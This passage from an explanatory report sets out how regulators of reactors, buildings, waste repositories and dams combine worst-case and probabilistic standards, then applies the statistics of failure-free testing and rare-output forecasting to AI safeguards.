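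The studies' medians were much closer than their means, partly because one high estimate can dominate a mean. Suppose four experts estimate the yearly probability of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, almost all of it from the fifth expert. Livermore consulted eleven experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion, largely as individuals. One of the five ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models, and that model dominated the mean at many sites. EPRI organized its earthquake specialists into six teams that shared data and discussed it in workshops, and it used a narrower range of ground-motion models.

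Livermore later questioned its experts again, with more discussion and a better explanation of what their answers implied. Its revised estimates, published by the NRC in 1994, were much lower and closer to EPRI's. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the analysts obtained and combined the experts' opinions. There were still too few large earthquakes in the East to check the estimates against, so the closer agreement doesn't prove that the lower figures were right.

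### An expert procedure that keeps disagreement

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI asked seven specialists to find a better way of using experts. Robert Budnitz chaired the group, called the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), and Cornell was a member. Its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were more procedural than technical.

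Under the SSHAC procedure, the experts' task is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that well-informed specialists would hold if they had studied the same evidence. An expert who favours one model must still give weight to a rival model that competent colleagues find credible.

The procedure has four levels of effort, and the most demanding uses a panel of experts who start from a common set of data. At workshops, proponents present and defend particular models while the others question them. Each panel member then sets advocacy aside and, as an evaluator, assigns weights to all the credible models. The members see how their choices affect the calculated hazard, explain their reasoning to each other and may revise their weights. A technical integrator runs the process and combines the results. The integrator tries to create conditions in which it is fair to weight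 the experts equally, but may weight them unequally if one expert's view is an outlier that the wider community would not support. Independent reviewers follow the work from the beginning.

The experts don't have to agree, because the analysts record their differences in a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible answer with a weight attached. In the two-source example, suppose the panel gives a 60% weight to the nearby fault being active and 40% to it being inactive. Shaking above 0.4 g has a return period of 6,000 years if the fault is active and about 148,000 years if it is inactive. The weighted mean rate is 0.6 × 165 + 0.4 × 7, or about 102 per million years, which corresponds to a return period of about 9,800 years. The final report shows both branches as well as the mean, so a regulator can see the disagreement about the fault, which the mean alone would hide.

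A test of the procedure in Switzerland drew a strong objection. Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the Application of the SSHAC Probability Method for Assessing Earthquake Hazards at Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, argued that it added one expert's uncertainty to another's and produced unrealistically high hazard estimates. He worked for one of the plants and supported his argument by comparing the results with records of past earthquakes. Musson and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Hazard Results for Switzerland and How Not to Do It*, replied that he had misunderstood the method and that his comparisons were unsound. Several of them had worked on the Swiss study, so neither side was disinterested. Historical records can show that an estimate of frequent strong shaking is too high, but a few centuries of records are little help in checking the level of shaking expected once in 10,000 years. Klügel's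 concern about inflated means applies more widely, and the first Livermore study had shown how easily one expert's opinion can dominate an average. The procedure reduces that danger by making experts defend their models, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole field shares.

### A probability taken from accepted plants

Regulators have to choose which point on a hazard curve to design for. In 1980, the NRC was reviewing nine older plants with an early version of Livermore's method but had no official probability to apply. Reiter and Jackson recommended design shaking that Livermore labelled "1000 year". They described its true return period only as "of the order of 1000 or 10,000 years", and considered this similar to the level the NRC had implicitly accepted in recent licences. Because the method was new, they also recommended a minimum based on recordings of magnitude 5.3 earthquakes.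 For rapid vibrations, this minimum was higher than the calculated shaking at three of the nine plants.

The NRC made this kind of comparison official in the 1990s. In *Amendments to 10 CFR Parts 50, 52, and 100*, a paper to the commissioners, the agency's senior staff official judged that Appendix A had produced suitably conservative designs (Taylor, 1996). But disagreements among experts had made licensing cumbersome, and with a probabilistic method, analysts could weigh the experts' models instead of having to choose between them. The new rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria Including Seismic and Earthquake Engineering Criteria* (1996), applied to new applications from January 1997 and left Appendix A in force for existing plants. It required applicants to address uncertainty but left the detailed method to a separate guide, which the agency could revise more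 easily than a regulation.

A draft of the guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Identification and Characterization of Seismic Sources and Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* (1995), explains where the probability came from. The staff selected 29 plants with relatively recent designs. For each one, they used Livermore's revised median hazard curves to estimate the yearly probability of shaking stronger than the plant's design earthquake at 5 and at 10 cycles per second, then averaged the two probabilities. The middle value of the 29 averages was 1 in 100,000 a year, and this became the reference probability for new plants.

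Because of how the standard was derived from existing plants, about half of them had a higher probability than the standard. This was acceptable if the existing plants were safe enough as a group, and Taylor expected the common figure to make safety more uniform across sites. But using this method meant assuming that the existing level was right. A regulator could set a limit for frontier AI models in the same way only after estimating the risk from models already in use, and nobody has a hazard curve for those models.

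The reference probability also depended on the science used to calculate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft recommended repeating the calculation if new methods or data significantly changed the hazard at the listed plants. If research doubled the estimated probability at all 29, the reference would rise to 1 in 50,000, and a new plant would have roughly the same design shaking as before, even though that shaking now seemed more likely. Recalculating keeps new plants comparable with old ones, but it could hide a general increase in danger.

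In 1980, Reiter and Jackson associated recent licences with return periods of 1,000 to 10,000 years. By 1995, the NRC staff's figure for recent plants was 100,000 years. The two figures were based on different plants and different estimates, and the later one used a median annual probability, which is usually lower than the mean and so gives a longer return period. A reader who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the NRC had made its standard at least ten times stricter.

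One supporter of the change, who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's case histories, feared that engineers would assume the hazard curves had captured every danger and would do less fieldwork. The guide partly addressed this by requiring new investigations at each site to check the existing studies. Under the 1995 draft, however, applicants were to update the hazard analysis only if doing so would raise the estimate.

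### A target for damage

In 2007, the NRC offered applicants another method in Regulatory Guide 1.208, *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion*. Its target is a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000 that an earthquake will cause the onset of significant permanent deformation in a structure or piece of equipment, a much earlier stage of damage than collapse. The earlier guide applied the same figure to the chance that shaking would exceed the design level, and used medians rather than means.

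The engineer finds the shaking with a mean yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and multiplies it by a design factor:

Design factor = the larger of 1 and 0.6 × R^0.8

R is the 1-in-100,000 shaking divided by the 1-in-10,000 shaking, so it measures how much stronger the rarer shaking is. If the two levels are 0.9 g and 0.3 g, R is 3 and the factor is 0.6 × 3^0.8, or about 1.44, which makes the design shaking about 0.43 g. In the two-source example, the two levels are about 1.0 g and 0.49 g, so the factor is only 1.06 and the design shaking is 0.52 g. The factor stays at 1 unless R is above about 1.9. When R exceeds 4.2, the guide allows the engineer to use 45% of the 1-in-100,000 shaking instead.

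A short calculation shows how the factor is connected to the target. The engineering standard behind the guide aims for no more than about a 1% chance of unacceptable damage at the design shaking. If strength varies according to a lognormal curve with a typical spread, β, of 0.4, the acceleration that would damage half of such components, C, is about 2.5 times the design shaking. If the hazard curve is also a straight line on logarithmic axes, the yearly chance of damage is:

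P = H(C) × e^(½(kβ)²), where k = 1/log₁₀R

With R = 3 and design shaking of 0.43 g, C is 1.1 g and P is about 1 in 107,000, very close to the target. If the engineer had left out the design factor and used 0.3 g, P would have been about 1 in 50,000. The design shaking has a yearly probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the component's extra strength accounts for the rest of the reduction.

This method requires a regulator to state how much damage is acceptable and how often, which makes the value judgment easier to see than setting a probability of shaking does. The target still covers one component at a time, but an accident may require several components to fail together, and many of the most important accident sequences also involve human errors or equipment failures that the earthquake did not cause. Budnitz and Mieler (2016), in *Toward a More Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Framework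 for the Regulation*, reviewed dozens of earthquake risk studies and found that nuclear plants were generally safe enough, but that the remaining risk varied considerably from plant to plant.

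## How worst cases and probabilities were combined

The NRC moved from worst-case to probabilistic earthquakes for new plants, but it kept worst cases in other parts of its rules. The people who set standards for buildings, dams and nuclear waste also ended up combining the two methods, usually after one of them gave an answer that engineers or scientists could not accept.

### The case for each kind of standard

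A worst-case standard is easy to check. Once the regulator has named the event, an inspector can calculate whether the system would survive it, and nobody has to defend an estimate of how often it happens. The standard may also cover unlisted events, since a plant that can survive a sudden break in its largest pipe should survive most smaller leaks.

A worst-case standard is hard to set because someone has to decide what counts as the worst. American rules required reactors to survive a broken pipe. They did not require reactors to survive a rupture of the steel vessel that holds the fuel, which would be worse, because regulators judged that a well-made vessel would not burst. Planning for a worst case can also draw money and attention away from more likely accidents. In 1986, an 18-inch feedwater pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers. *Reassessing Double-Ended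 Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pipe's wall had worn from half an inch thick to as little as a twentieth of an inch. The pipe was outside the reactor coolant system, and much of the plant's design had been based on a break in that system's largest pipe.

A probability lets a regulator compare unlike hazards and hold different sites to the same standard. It can also show where further work would do the most good. A worst-case check of each part of a plant would not show that the plant's risks were unbalanced. Budnitz and Mieler concluded from earthquake risk studies that many plants had this problem, partly because engineers had designed each structure and component separately.

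But a regulator may have no way to verify the number. Engineers would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident to confirm from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that one happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

### The largest pipe in a reactor

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power according to the Congressional Research Service, so the core can melt if the reactor loses its cooling water. In 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission required emergency cooling systems to cope with pipe breaks of every size, up to a "double-ended guillotine break," in which the largest pipe in the coolant system breaks instantly and water pours from both ends. During such a break, the metal tubes around the fuel had to stay below 2,200°F and stay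 intact enough to hold the fuel in place.

Regulators chose this break because engineers at the time knew little about how pipes fracture. They reasoned that a plant able to withstand it could withstand any realistic pipe failure. They did not think the break was likely. The Congressional Research Service gives the NRC's estimate of its frequency as about once per 100,000 years of reactor operation.

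No commercial reactor has ever had a guillotine break. Weaver and colleagues, writing for Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, estimate that protecting against one costs hundreds of millions of dollars over a reactor's life. They regard the clean record as the most compelling evidence that the break isn't credible. On its own, the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if guillotine breaks happened once in 6,700 reactor-years, which is 15 times the rate the NRC estimates, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 20,000 reactor-years.

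The evidence from metallurgy is stronger. The steel in these pipes is ductile, so cracks grow steadily and a pipe normally leaks long before it could break. One international database holds more than 5,100 records of damaged or failed piping, and none is a guillotine break. Operators can find leaks and thinning walls, so they have a chance to act before a pipe breaks.

The NRC has been trying to replace the rule for about two decades. An early version of the replacement, *Draft Rule Conceptual Basis and Draft Rule Language for Proposed Rulemaking*, described the existing standard as a "worst-case hypothetical accident scenario". The NRC published a revised proposal in 2009, and its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2010, but it never took effect. In July 2026 the agency revived the idea in a much larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

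The new rule would divide breaks at a "transition break size". To set it, the NRC asked specialists to estimate how often breaks of each size would occur, because it could not get this from data or models. It then looked for the size with an estimated frequency of once in 100,000 reactor-years. For pressurized water reactors, the most common type, the specialists' cautious estimates put this size at 6 to 10 inches in diameter.

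The staff raised this figure to allow for errors in the estimates, causes the specialists had not considered, and pipes in places more prone to damage. They settled on the size of the largest pipe attached to the main coolant loop, which typically has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. The main loop's own pipes are about 30 inches across and have much thicker walls. Because the final cutoff is based on a visible feature of the plant, inspectors can check it without knowing the exact frequencies.

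The new rule would make the opening in the assumed accident about one-fourteenth as large. A guillotine break in a 30-inch pipe leaves two openings with a combined area of about 1,400 square inches. The rule would count only one opening, of about 100 square inches for an 11.2-inch pipe.

Companies that chose the new rule could treat any larger break as a beyond-design-basis accident. They would still have to show that the plant could cope with every break up to the old worst case, but under easier assumptions. They could use realistic calculations instead of pessimistic ones, count on equipment that does not meet the strictest quality rules, and assume that outside power stayed on and no other equipment failed. The NRC expects some plants to become safer because engineers could adjust their cooling systems to suit smaller and likelier breaks. Other plants might raise their power output, which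 could increase the risk slightly.

The industry also wants to keep fuel in reactors longer, which is a more troubling reason for the change. In a 2006 test in Norway, a segment of heavily used fuel lost a large amount of material through a rupture in its tube, and more than 40% of the fuel had turned almost to powder. Under the 1974 rule, a company might have to show that a core could still be cooled after fuel had escaped in this way. The NRC expects realistic analysis of large breaks to eliminate or greatly reduce the escaped fuel in the calculations. This is reasonable if the old assumptions were too pessimistic. But the fuel would behave no better in a real break, so the argument depends on the frequency estimates being right.

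To recheck those estimates, NRC staff ran new fracture simulations covering 80 years of operation, compared pipe damage before and after 2005, and consulted colleagues and two of the original specialists. All of these checks suggested that the old figures were still cautious. However, the two returning specialists provided little independent confirmation, and the staff did not examine reactor designs newer than those operating at the end of 2015.

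Weaver and colleagues wanted a formal rule to remove the guillotine break from the design basis, instead of exemptions for individual plants. The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance*, published in November 2025, was narrower and set out when staff could treat breaks at certain locations as beyond the design basis. The July proposal would go further, but it was apparently still pending in late October 2026. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order behind the package.

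### The cap in American building codes

Building codes use a worst case to limit the earthquake shaking calculated from probabilities. The current American standard, ASCE 7-22, starts with the level of shaking an ordinary building must be designed for to have a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. Near a very active fault, this level can be higher than engineers expect from even a large earthquake on that fault. The standard therefore uses the lower of this level and a worst-case value.

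To find the worst-case value, engineers identify the earthquakes that contribute most to the hazard at the site. They take the largest 84th-percentile shaking that any of them would produce. About one in six such earthquakes would shake the site harder than this, so even the "worst case" contains a probability. The standard also sets a minimum for the cap, so that a modest fault can't pull the design too low. The whole rule fits in one line:

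S = the smaller of P and (the larger of D and L)

P is the probabilistic shaking, D is the worst-case shaking, L is the minimum for the cap, and S is the resulting shaking level. Suppose L is 1.5 g. If P is 2.5 g and D is 2.0 g, the cap is D and S is 2.0 g. If P is 1.8 g and D is 1.2 g, the cap is L, because D is below the minimum, and S is 1.5 g. If P is 0.8 g, it is below the cap, as in most of the country, and S is 0.8 g. Engineers then design ordinary buildings for two-thirds of S, because buildings can usually withstand more shaking than they are designed for.

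Supporters of the cap argue that the fault is the best-understood part of the problem. Geologists can measure its length and estimate the largest earthquake it could produce, while the highest values of P come from the extremes of a statistical curve. Designing for those values would also make construction near the faults more expensive.

The objection to the cap is that it leaves people near the most active faults with less protection than everyone else, although the rest of the method was meant to equalize risk. If the cap reduces the design shaking by 20%, and the frequency of shaking falls with the cube of its strength, a building's chance of collapse in 50 years rises from 1% to nearly 2%. Extreme shaking also occurs more often where the fault frequently produces large earthquakes.

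Project 17, a joint committee of engineers and seismologists, reviewed the cap before the 2022 edition. The standard kept the cap but changed how engineers choose the earthquakes used to set it. Earlier editions had used a "characteristic" earthquake for each fault, which no longer fitted the USGS's models, in which one earthquake can rupture several faults together. Engineers now find the candidates within the probabilistic calculation itself and ignore those that contribute very little, so the cap depends partly on the calculation whose results it limits.

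### Impossible shaking at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the planned site of the main American repository for highly radioactive waste. Federal rules required the Department of Energy to consider any event with at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in 10,000 years. That is about 1 in 100 million a year, far below the probabilities used for reactors or buildings.

The department's earthquake study, finished in 1998, was among the most thorough ever attempted. Six teams of three specialists assessed the faults, and seven other experts assessed ground motion. In *Earthquake Spectra*, Stepp and colleagues (2001) reported the shaking at design probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. When analysts followed the study's hazard curves down to 1 in 100 million a year, they got a peak acceleration of about 11 g and a peak ground velocity of about 13 metres per second.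 The fastest ground motion instruments had recorded in any earthquake was about 3 metres per second.

Many seismologists thought the rock could not transmit such shaking. The figures came from the unlimited scatter in the ground-motion models and from the experts' uncertainty about those models. In the earlier two-source example, the same kind of scatter puts the 1-in-100-million level at about 3.8 g. Reaching that level would require shaking from the nearby fault more than four standard deviations above its median of 0.2 g, and too few earthquakes have been recorded to test whether the curve still holds that far out.

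Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) then looked for a physical limit. In *Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, they simulated the most violent fault rupture that the stress in the Earth's crust could support, with waves from every part of the fault reinforcing each other at the repository. The greatest horizontal velocity they could produce was 3.6 metres per second. The 1998 study had given higher velocities for probabilities below about 1 in a million a year, so the limit ruled those out. The limit on vertical velocity was 5.7 metres per second, which was higher than the study's figures down to 1 in 100 million a year, so those figures stood.

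Separate evidence came from James Brune, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, who had found precariously balanced boulders near the mountain that strong shaking would have toppled. If a boulder has stood for 10,000 years, shaking strong enough to topple it probably happens less than once in 3,300 years. Such boulders are a useful check on a hazard curve at ordinary design probabilities, but they provide almost no evidence about probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million.

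The mountain's rock provided a longer record. It is volcanic, about 12.8 million years old, and contains layers full of small cavities that extreme shaking should have crushed. Geologists found no widespread damage of this kind. By the same reasoning as for the boulders, shaking that strong probably happens less than once in about 4 million years. That limit is still more than 20 times higher than the required probability, and it depends on laboratory estimates of how much shaking the rock could withstand.

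The Department of Energy used the evidence from the rock to lower its hazard curve, which reduced the 1-in-100-million velocity to about 4 metres per second. It moved to withdraw its licence application in 2010, and nobody has built the repository. The episode shows that a careful expert procedure can produce absurd results when analysts extend it to probabilities 10,000 times lower than those it was designed for. The seismologists recognized the error because they knew something about the strength of rock.

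### The most rain that could fall on a dam

Dam engineers have moved in the opposite direction, from a physical maximum towards a probability. For dams whose failure would kill many people, American engineers have usually designed for the flood that would follow the "probable maximum precipitation". Traditionally, this meant the greatest depth of rain physically possible over an area of a given size in a given time.

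To estimate the most rain that could fall on a dam's catchment, meteorologists take the largest storms on record in the region and select those they think could have happened there. They then increase each storm's rainfall to match the most moisture that the air over the catchment could hold. For example, if a storm dropped 20 inches of rain from air containing 2 inches of water, and the local maximum is 2.6 inches, the adjusted storm would drop 20 × 2.6/2, or 26 inches. Finally, they draw a curve over the highest results.

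Engineers can follow this procedure without estimating a probability, but the result is not a true maximum. It depends on which storms people recorded and how far meteorologists were willing to move them, a judgment much like assigning earthquakes to tectonic provinces. It also assumes that a storm with more moisture would turn the same share of it into rain. Because the method doesn't estimate how often such rainfall would occur, two dams designed for their "maximum" rainfall may face quite different risks.

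Australian engineers had already attached probabilities to the maximum. Their national flood guidelines, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, put the yearly chance of exceeding it at about 1 in 10 million for catchments of up to 100 square kilometres and 1 in 10,000 for catchments of 100,000 square kilometres. By the guidelines' own estimate, these figures could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Even so, they show that the maximum isn't a true limit and that designing for it protects some dams better than others.

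In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, the US National Academies (2024) recommended abandoning the idea of an upper limit on rainfall. They proposed defining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded during a specified climate period. The definition specifies a period because warmer air holds more moisture, so a fixed maximum would go out of date. They recommended that meteorologists estimate the depth by running detailed atmospheric models many times to simulate far more extreme storms than anyone has recorded.

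The definition doesn't specify how low "extremely low" should be, so regulators will have to choose. They will also rely on simulated storms, and nobody can compare the rarest of these with real ones. The 2022 PRECIP Act requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to update the national estimates. NOAA has begun, but the report covering most of the eastern United States dates from 1978. Many engineers still use that report or newer studies commissioned by individual states.

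### Sorting reactor accidents by frequency

Designers of new kinds of reactor can't simply reuse the standard list of accidents, since a reactor cooled by molten salt or gas may have no large water pipe to break. The nuclear industry therefore developed a method that starts with the frequencies of event sequences, each consisting of an initial fault and everything that follows it. The NRC accepted the method in 2020 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

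Designers expect event sequences with a frequency of at least 1 in 100 a year to happen during a plant's life. Those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are design-basis events, and those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 million are beyond the design basis. The permitted radiation dose at the edge of the site rises as the frequency falls, an approach that builds on the Farmer curve. The limit is 1 rem at 1 in 100, 25 rem at 1 in 10,000 and 750 rem at 1 in 2 million. The NRC estimates that each rem adds about 4 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so 25 rem adds about 1 in 100. A dose of 750 rem would kill most people who were not treated.

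Designers must also check the plant in a more traditional way. They derive a set of design-basis accidents from the design-basis events and assume that only equipment of the highest quality works. A mistake in the estimated failure frequency of some backup system therefore can't make the plant look safe in this test.

Part 53, a separate set of American rules, now lets companies use the frequency-based approach for all types of reactor. The NRC (2026) announced the final version on 25 March, and Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* gives its effective date as 29 April. Companies may still apply under the older rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports a limit of 25 rem for design-basis accidents, with separate criteria for other events.

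The NRC's July proposal (2026) would also add frequency classes to the older rules. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) sets out the draft limits, which apply only to the initial fault.

| Class | Frequency of the initial fault, per reactor-year | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 or more | Pessimistic analysis of the highest-quality safety equipment |
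| Beyond-design-basis event | From 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 1 million | Realistic analysis, counting other equipment that the fault leaves working; margins must be adequate |
| Not credible | Less than 1 in 1 million | None, unless another rule requires it |

The two methods can put the same accident in different classes. Suppose a pump fails once in 50 years and its backup fails once in every 1,000 attempts to start it. The draft classifies the accident by the frequency of the initial fault, so it is a design-basis event. The industry's method uses the frequency of the whole sequence, in which both pumps fail. That is 1 in 50,000 a year, which puts the accident beyond the design basis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that such differences could cause confusion. The NRC prefers to use the initial fault because a company can estimate its frequency without a full risk assessment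 of the plant.

The draft sensibly guards against poor data by requiring a company to classify an event by the upper 95% limit of its estimated frequency. If the best estimate is 1 in 50,000 a year but the upper limit is 1 in 5,000, the event stays in the design basis. Poor data therefore lead to a stricter test, which gives the company a reason to collect better data.

The committee supported the general approach but doubted that meeting the older rules would automatically give unusual reactors enough layers of protection. Those rules require plants to cope with a few specific beyond-design-basis events, such as a total loss of alternating-current power, because experience with water-cooled reactors had shown that these events were dangerous. There is little experience with new designs, and their most important accidents may be different.

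The draft also keeps a worst case without assigning it a frequency. Applicants would still have to assume a substantial release of radioactive material from the fuel and show that the plant's barriers would limit the radiation dose outside the plant, even if the risk study found no credible way for the release to happen.

### Caps and floors

Most of these settlements relied on a worst case where people trusted the probabilities least. The worst case served either as a cap on estimates that seemed too high or as a floor that guaranteed some protection when estimates seemed too low. The building code uses both. At Yucca Mountain, physical evidence capped the hazard curve only at probabilities far beyond the data. For reactors, the assumed release of radioactive material and the continuing requirement to cope with a break in the largest pipe are both floors.

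Dams fit the pattern less well, because scientists came to distrust the worst-case maximum and replaced it with a probability that may be just as hard to verify. Using a worst case instead of a doubtful probability helps only when the evidence for the worst case is better.

This is a serious problem for AI because no known physical law limits the harm it could cause. The building code's cap relies on the size of faults, the one at Yucca Mountain on the strength of rock, and the traditional rainfall maximum on the moisture that air can hold. If an AI risk model gave an absurdly high figure for deaths or damage, analysts would have no such limit to show that it was wrong.

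The largest pipe is a different kind of limit, because engineers chose its size when they designed the plant. A company that uses an AI model can set similar limits, such as how much money the model can transfer without a person's approval, and then plan for the loss of that whole amount. Those limits would not restrict what someone else could do with a copy of the same model on their own computers.

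Floors are easier to apply to AI because setting one doesn't require knowing the worst possible case. A regulator could name a severe attack and require every frontier model's safeguards to withstand it, however unlikely the developer estimates that attack to be.

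## What AI tests that end without a catastrophe can show

Developers have to rely mostly on tests to show that a model's safeguards would withstand a severe attack, and almost none of those tests will end in anything like a catastrophe. A simple rule estimates how much evidence a series of tests without failures provides, but engineers working on aircraft software discovered its limits more than thirty years ago. AI researchers have since tried to learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

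### The arithmetic of no failures

Suppose every trial has the same chance of failure, p, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. A developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that the rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

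The AI company in the earlier example had tested its safeguards against only 200 misuse attempts. Even if the safeguards stopped all 200, this rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5%, or 15,000 times the one-in-a-million limit the company had to meet. The true rate might be far lower, but 200 trials are too few to establish that. Even after three million trials without a failure, the upper limit would be one in a million, which is a thousand failures a day in a service that answers a billion requests a day.

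The rule also requires independent trials. A developer could easily generate three million prompts by making small changes to 300 attack ideas. If the model resists all 300 ideas, most of the prompts add little evidence, and the set provides almost no evidence about ideas it leaves out.

### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the computer met the target, they would have to run all 10,000 copies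 for about 340 years without a failure.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and testers would wait about 340,000 years to see the last one cause a failure.

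They found an exception for software that acts rarely in service but runs quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a month but engineers can test it on ten inputs a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same target. Some AI tests fit this exception because a model answers a question in seconds and a developer can run many copies at once. Three million single-answer tests would be expensive but possible. But a developer could not run three million tests of whether someone could build a weapon with a model's help over several months.

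Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a tester starts with no opinion about the software, t hours without a failure justify only an even chance of another t hours without one. In general, the chance of running a further s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. A tester who believes after 1,000 hours that the software will probably last a million must have believed nearly the same thing before the test.

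The tester could justify that belief with other evidence, such as the developer's record. But if all n products made with a method have succeeded, and the tester had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh product will not succeed. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need to repeat the long test after each one. AI developers have the same problem whenever they retrain a model.

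A developer cannot establish how rarely two safeguards fail together by testing each one separately, because software failures tend not to be independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat a second, even if separate teams wrote them. If two safeguards each failed once in 1,000 attacks and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million, and a few thousand tests of each would be enough to show this. But suppose 1% of attacks are hard, each safeguard independently fails against a tenth of the hard ones, and neither ever fails against the rest. Each safeguard still fails once in 1,000 attacks, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

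The reason software is harder to test than a bridge is directly relevant to severity measures. An engineer can load a bridge beyond anything it will meet in service, and if it survives, it should survive ordinary loads. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, so a tester has no equivalent load to increase.

### A proposed certificate for AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems that borrows from aircraft certification. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability. As in a design-basis standard, the authority sets the reference level and the performance test before anyone sees the results.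 An outside body can repeat the test without access to the system's internal workings, and the developer must repeat it after any major update.

The test begins with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The tester makes many small random changes to the photograph and records the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal curve, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester can use the curve to calculate the chance that such a change will make the system choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds an allowance for sampling error.

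The normal curve lets the tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if it fits the scores far into the tail. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of an exact count on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal curve. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

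The allowance for sampling error is also impractical at such low limits. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(1/α)/(2t²) samples for an error of at most t, where α is the permitted chance of being wrong. With t at one in a billion and α at 1%, the tester needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. If the tester instead counted failures and found none, 4.6 billion would be enough. Their example, a car's emergency braking system, illustrates the procedure but does not certify a real system. They also compare a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a car's camera takes many images a second.

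The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, so it suits a braking system much better than a general-purpose model that people want to misuse. The proposal's more useful contribution to AI catastrophe standards is that it sets the acceptable risk before testing, so a developer can't adjust it after seeing the results.

### Measuring how close each query comes

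A pass-or-fail test records the same result for a model that would never give a dangerous answer and one that would give it once in 500 tries. A language model chooses its words at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same query can produce different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the pass-or-fail result with a continuous measure, the probability that a given query produces the unwanted output, which it calls the elicitation probability. Testers can use this measure to study near misses before a failure occurs.

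They then apply extreme value theory to the riskiest queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share that matches real use, such as one query in 100,000.

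The straight line corresponds to a tail shape ξ of zero for the scores, so each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest expected score by the same amount. The conversion in the second step keeps the forecast probability below 100% however far the line extends.

For example, suppose measurements show that the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. These probabilities have scores of −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold step. Two more steps, to the riskiest 0.001% of queries, give a score of −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

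| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of the unwanted output | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (1.7%) | Forecast |

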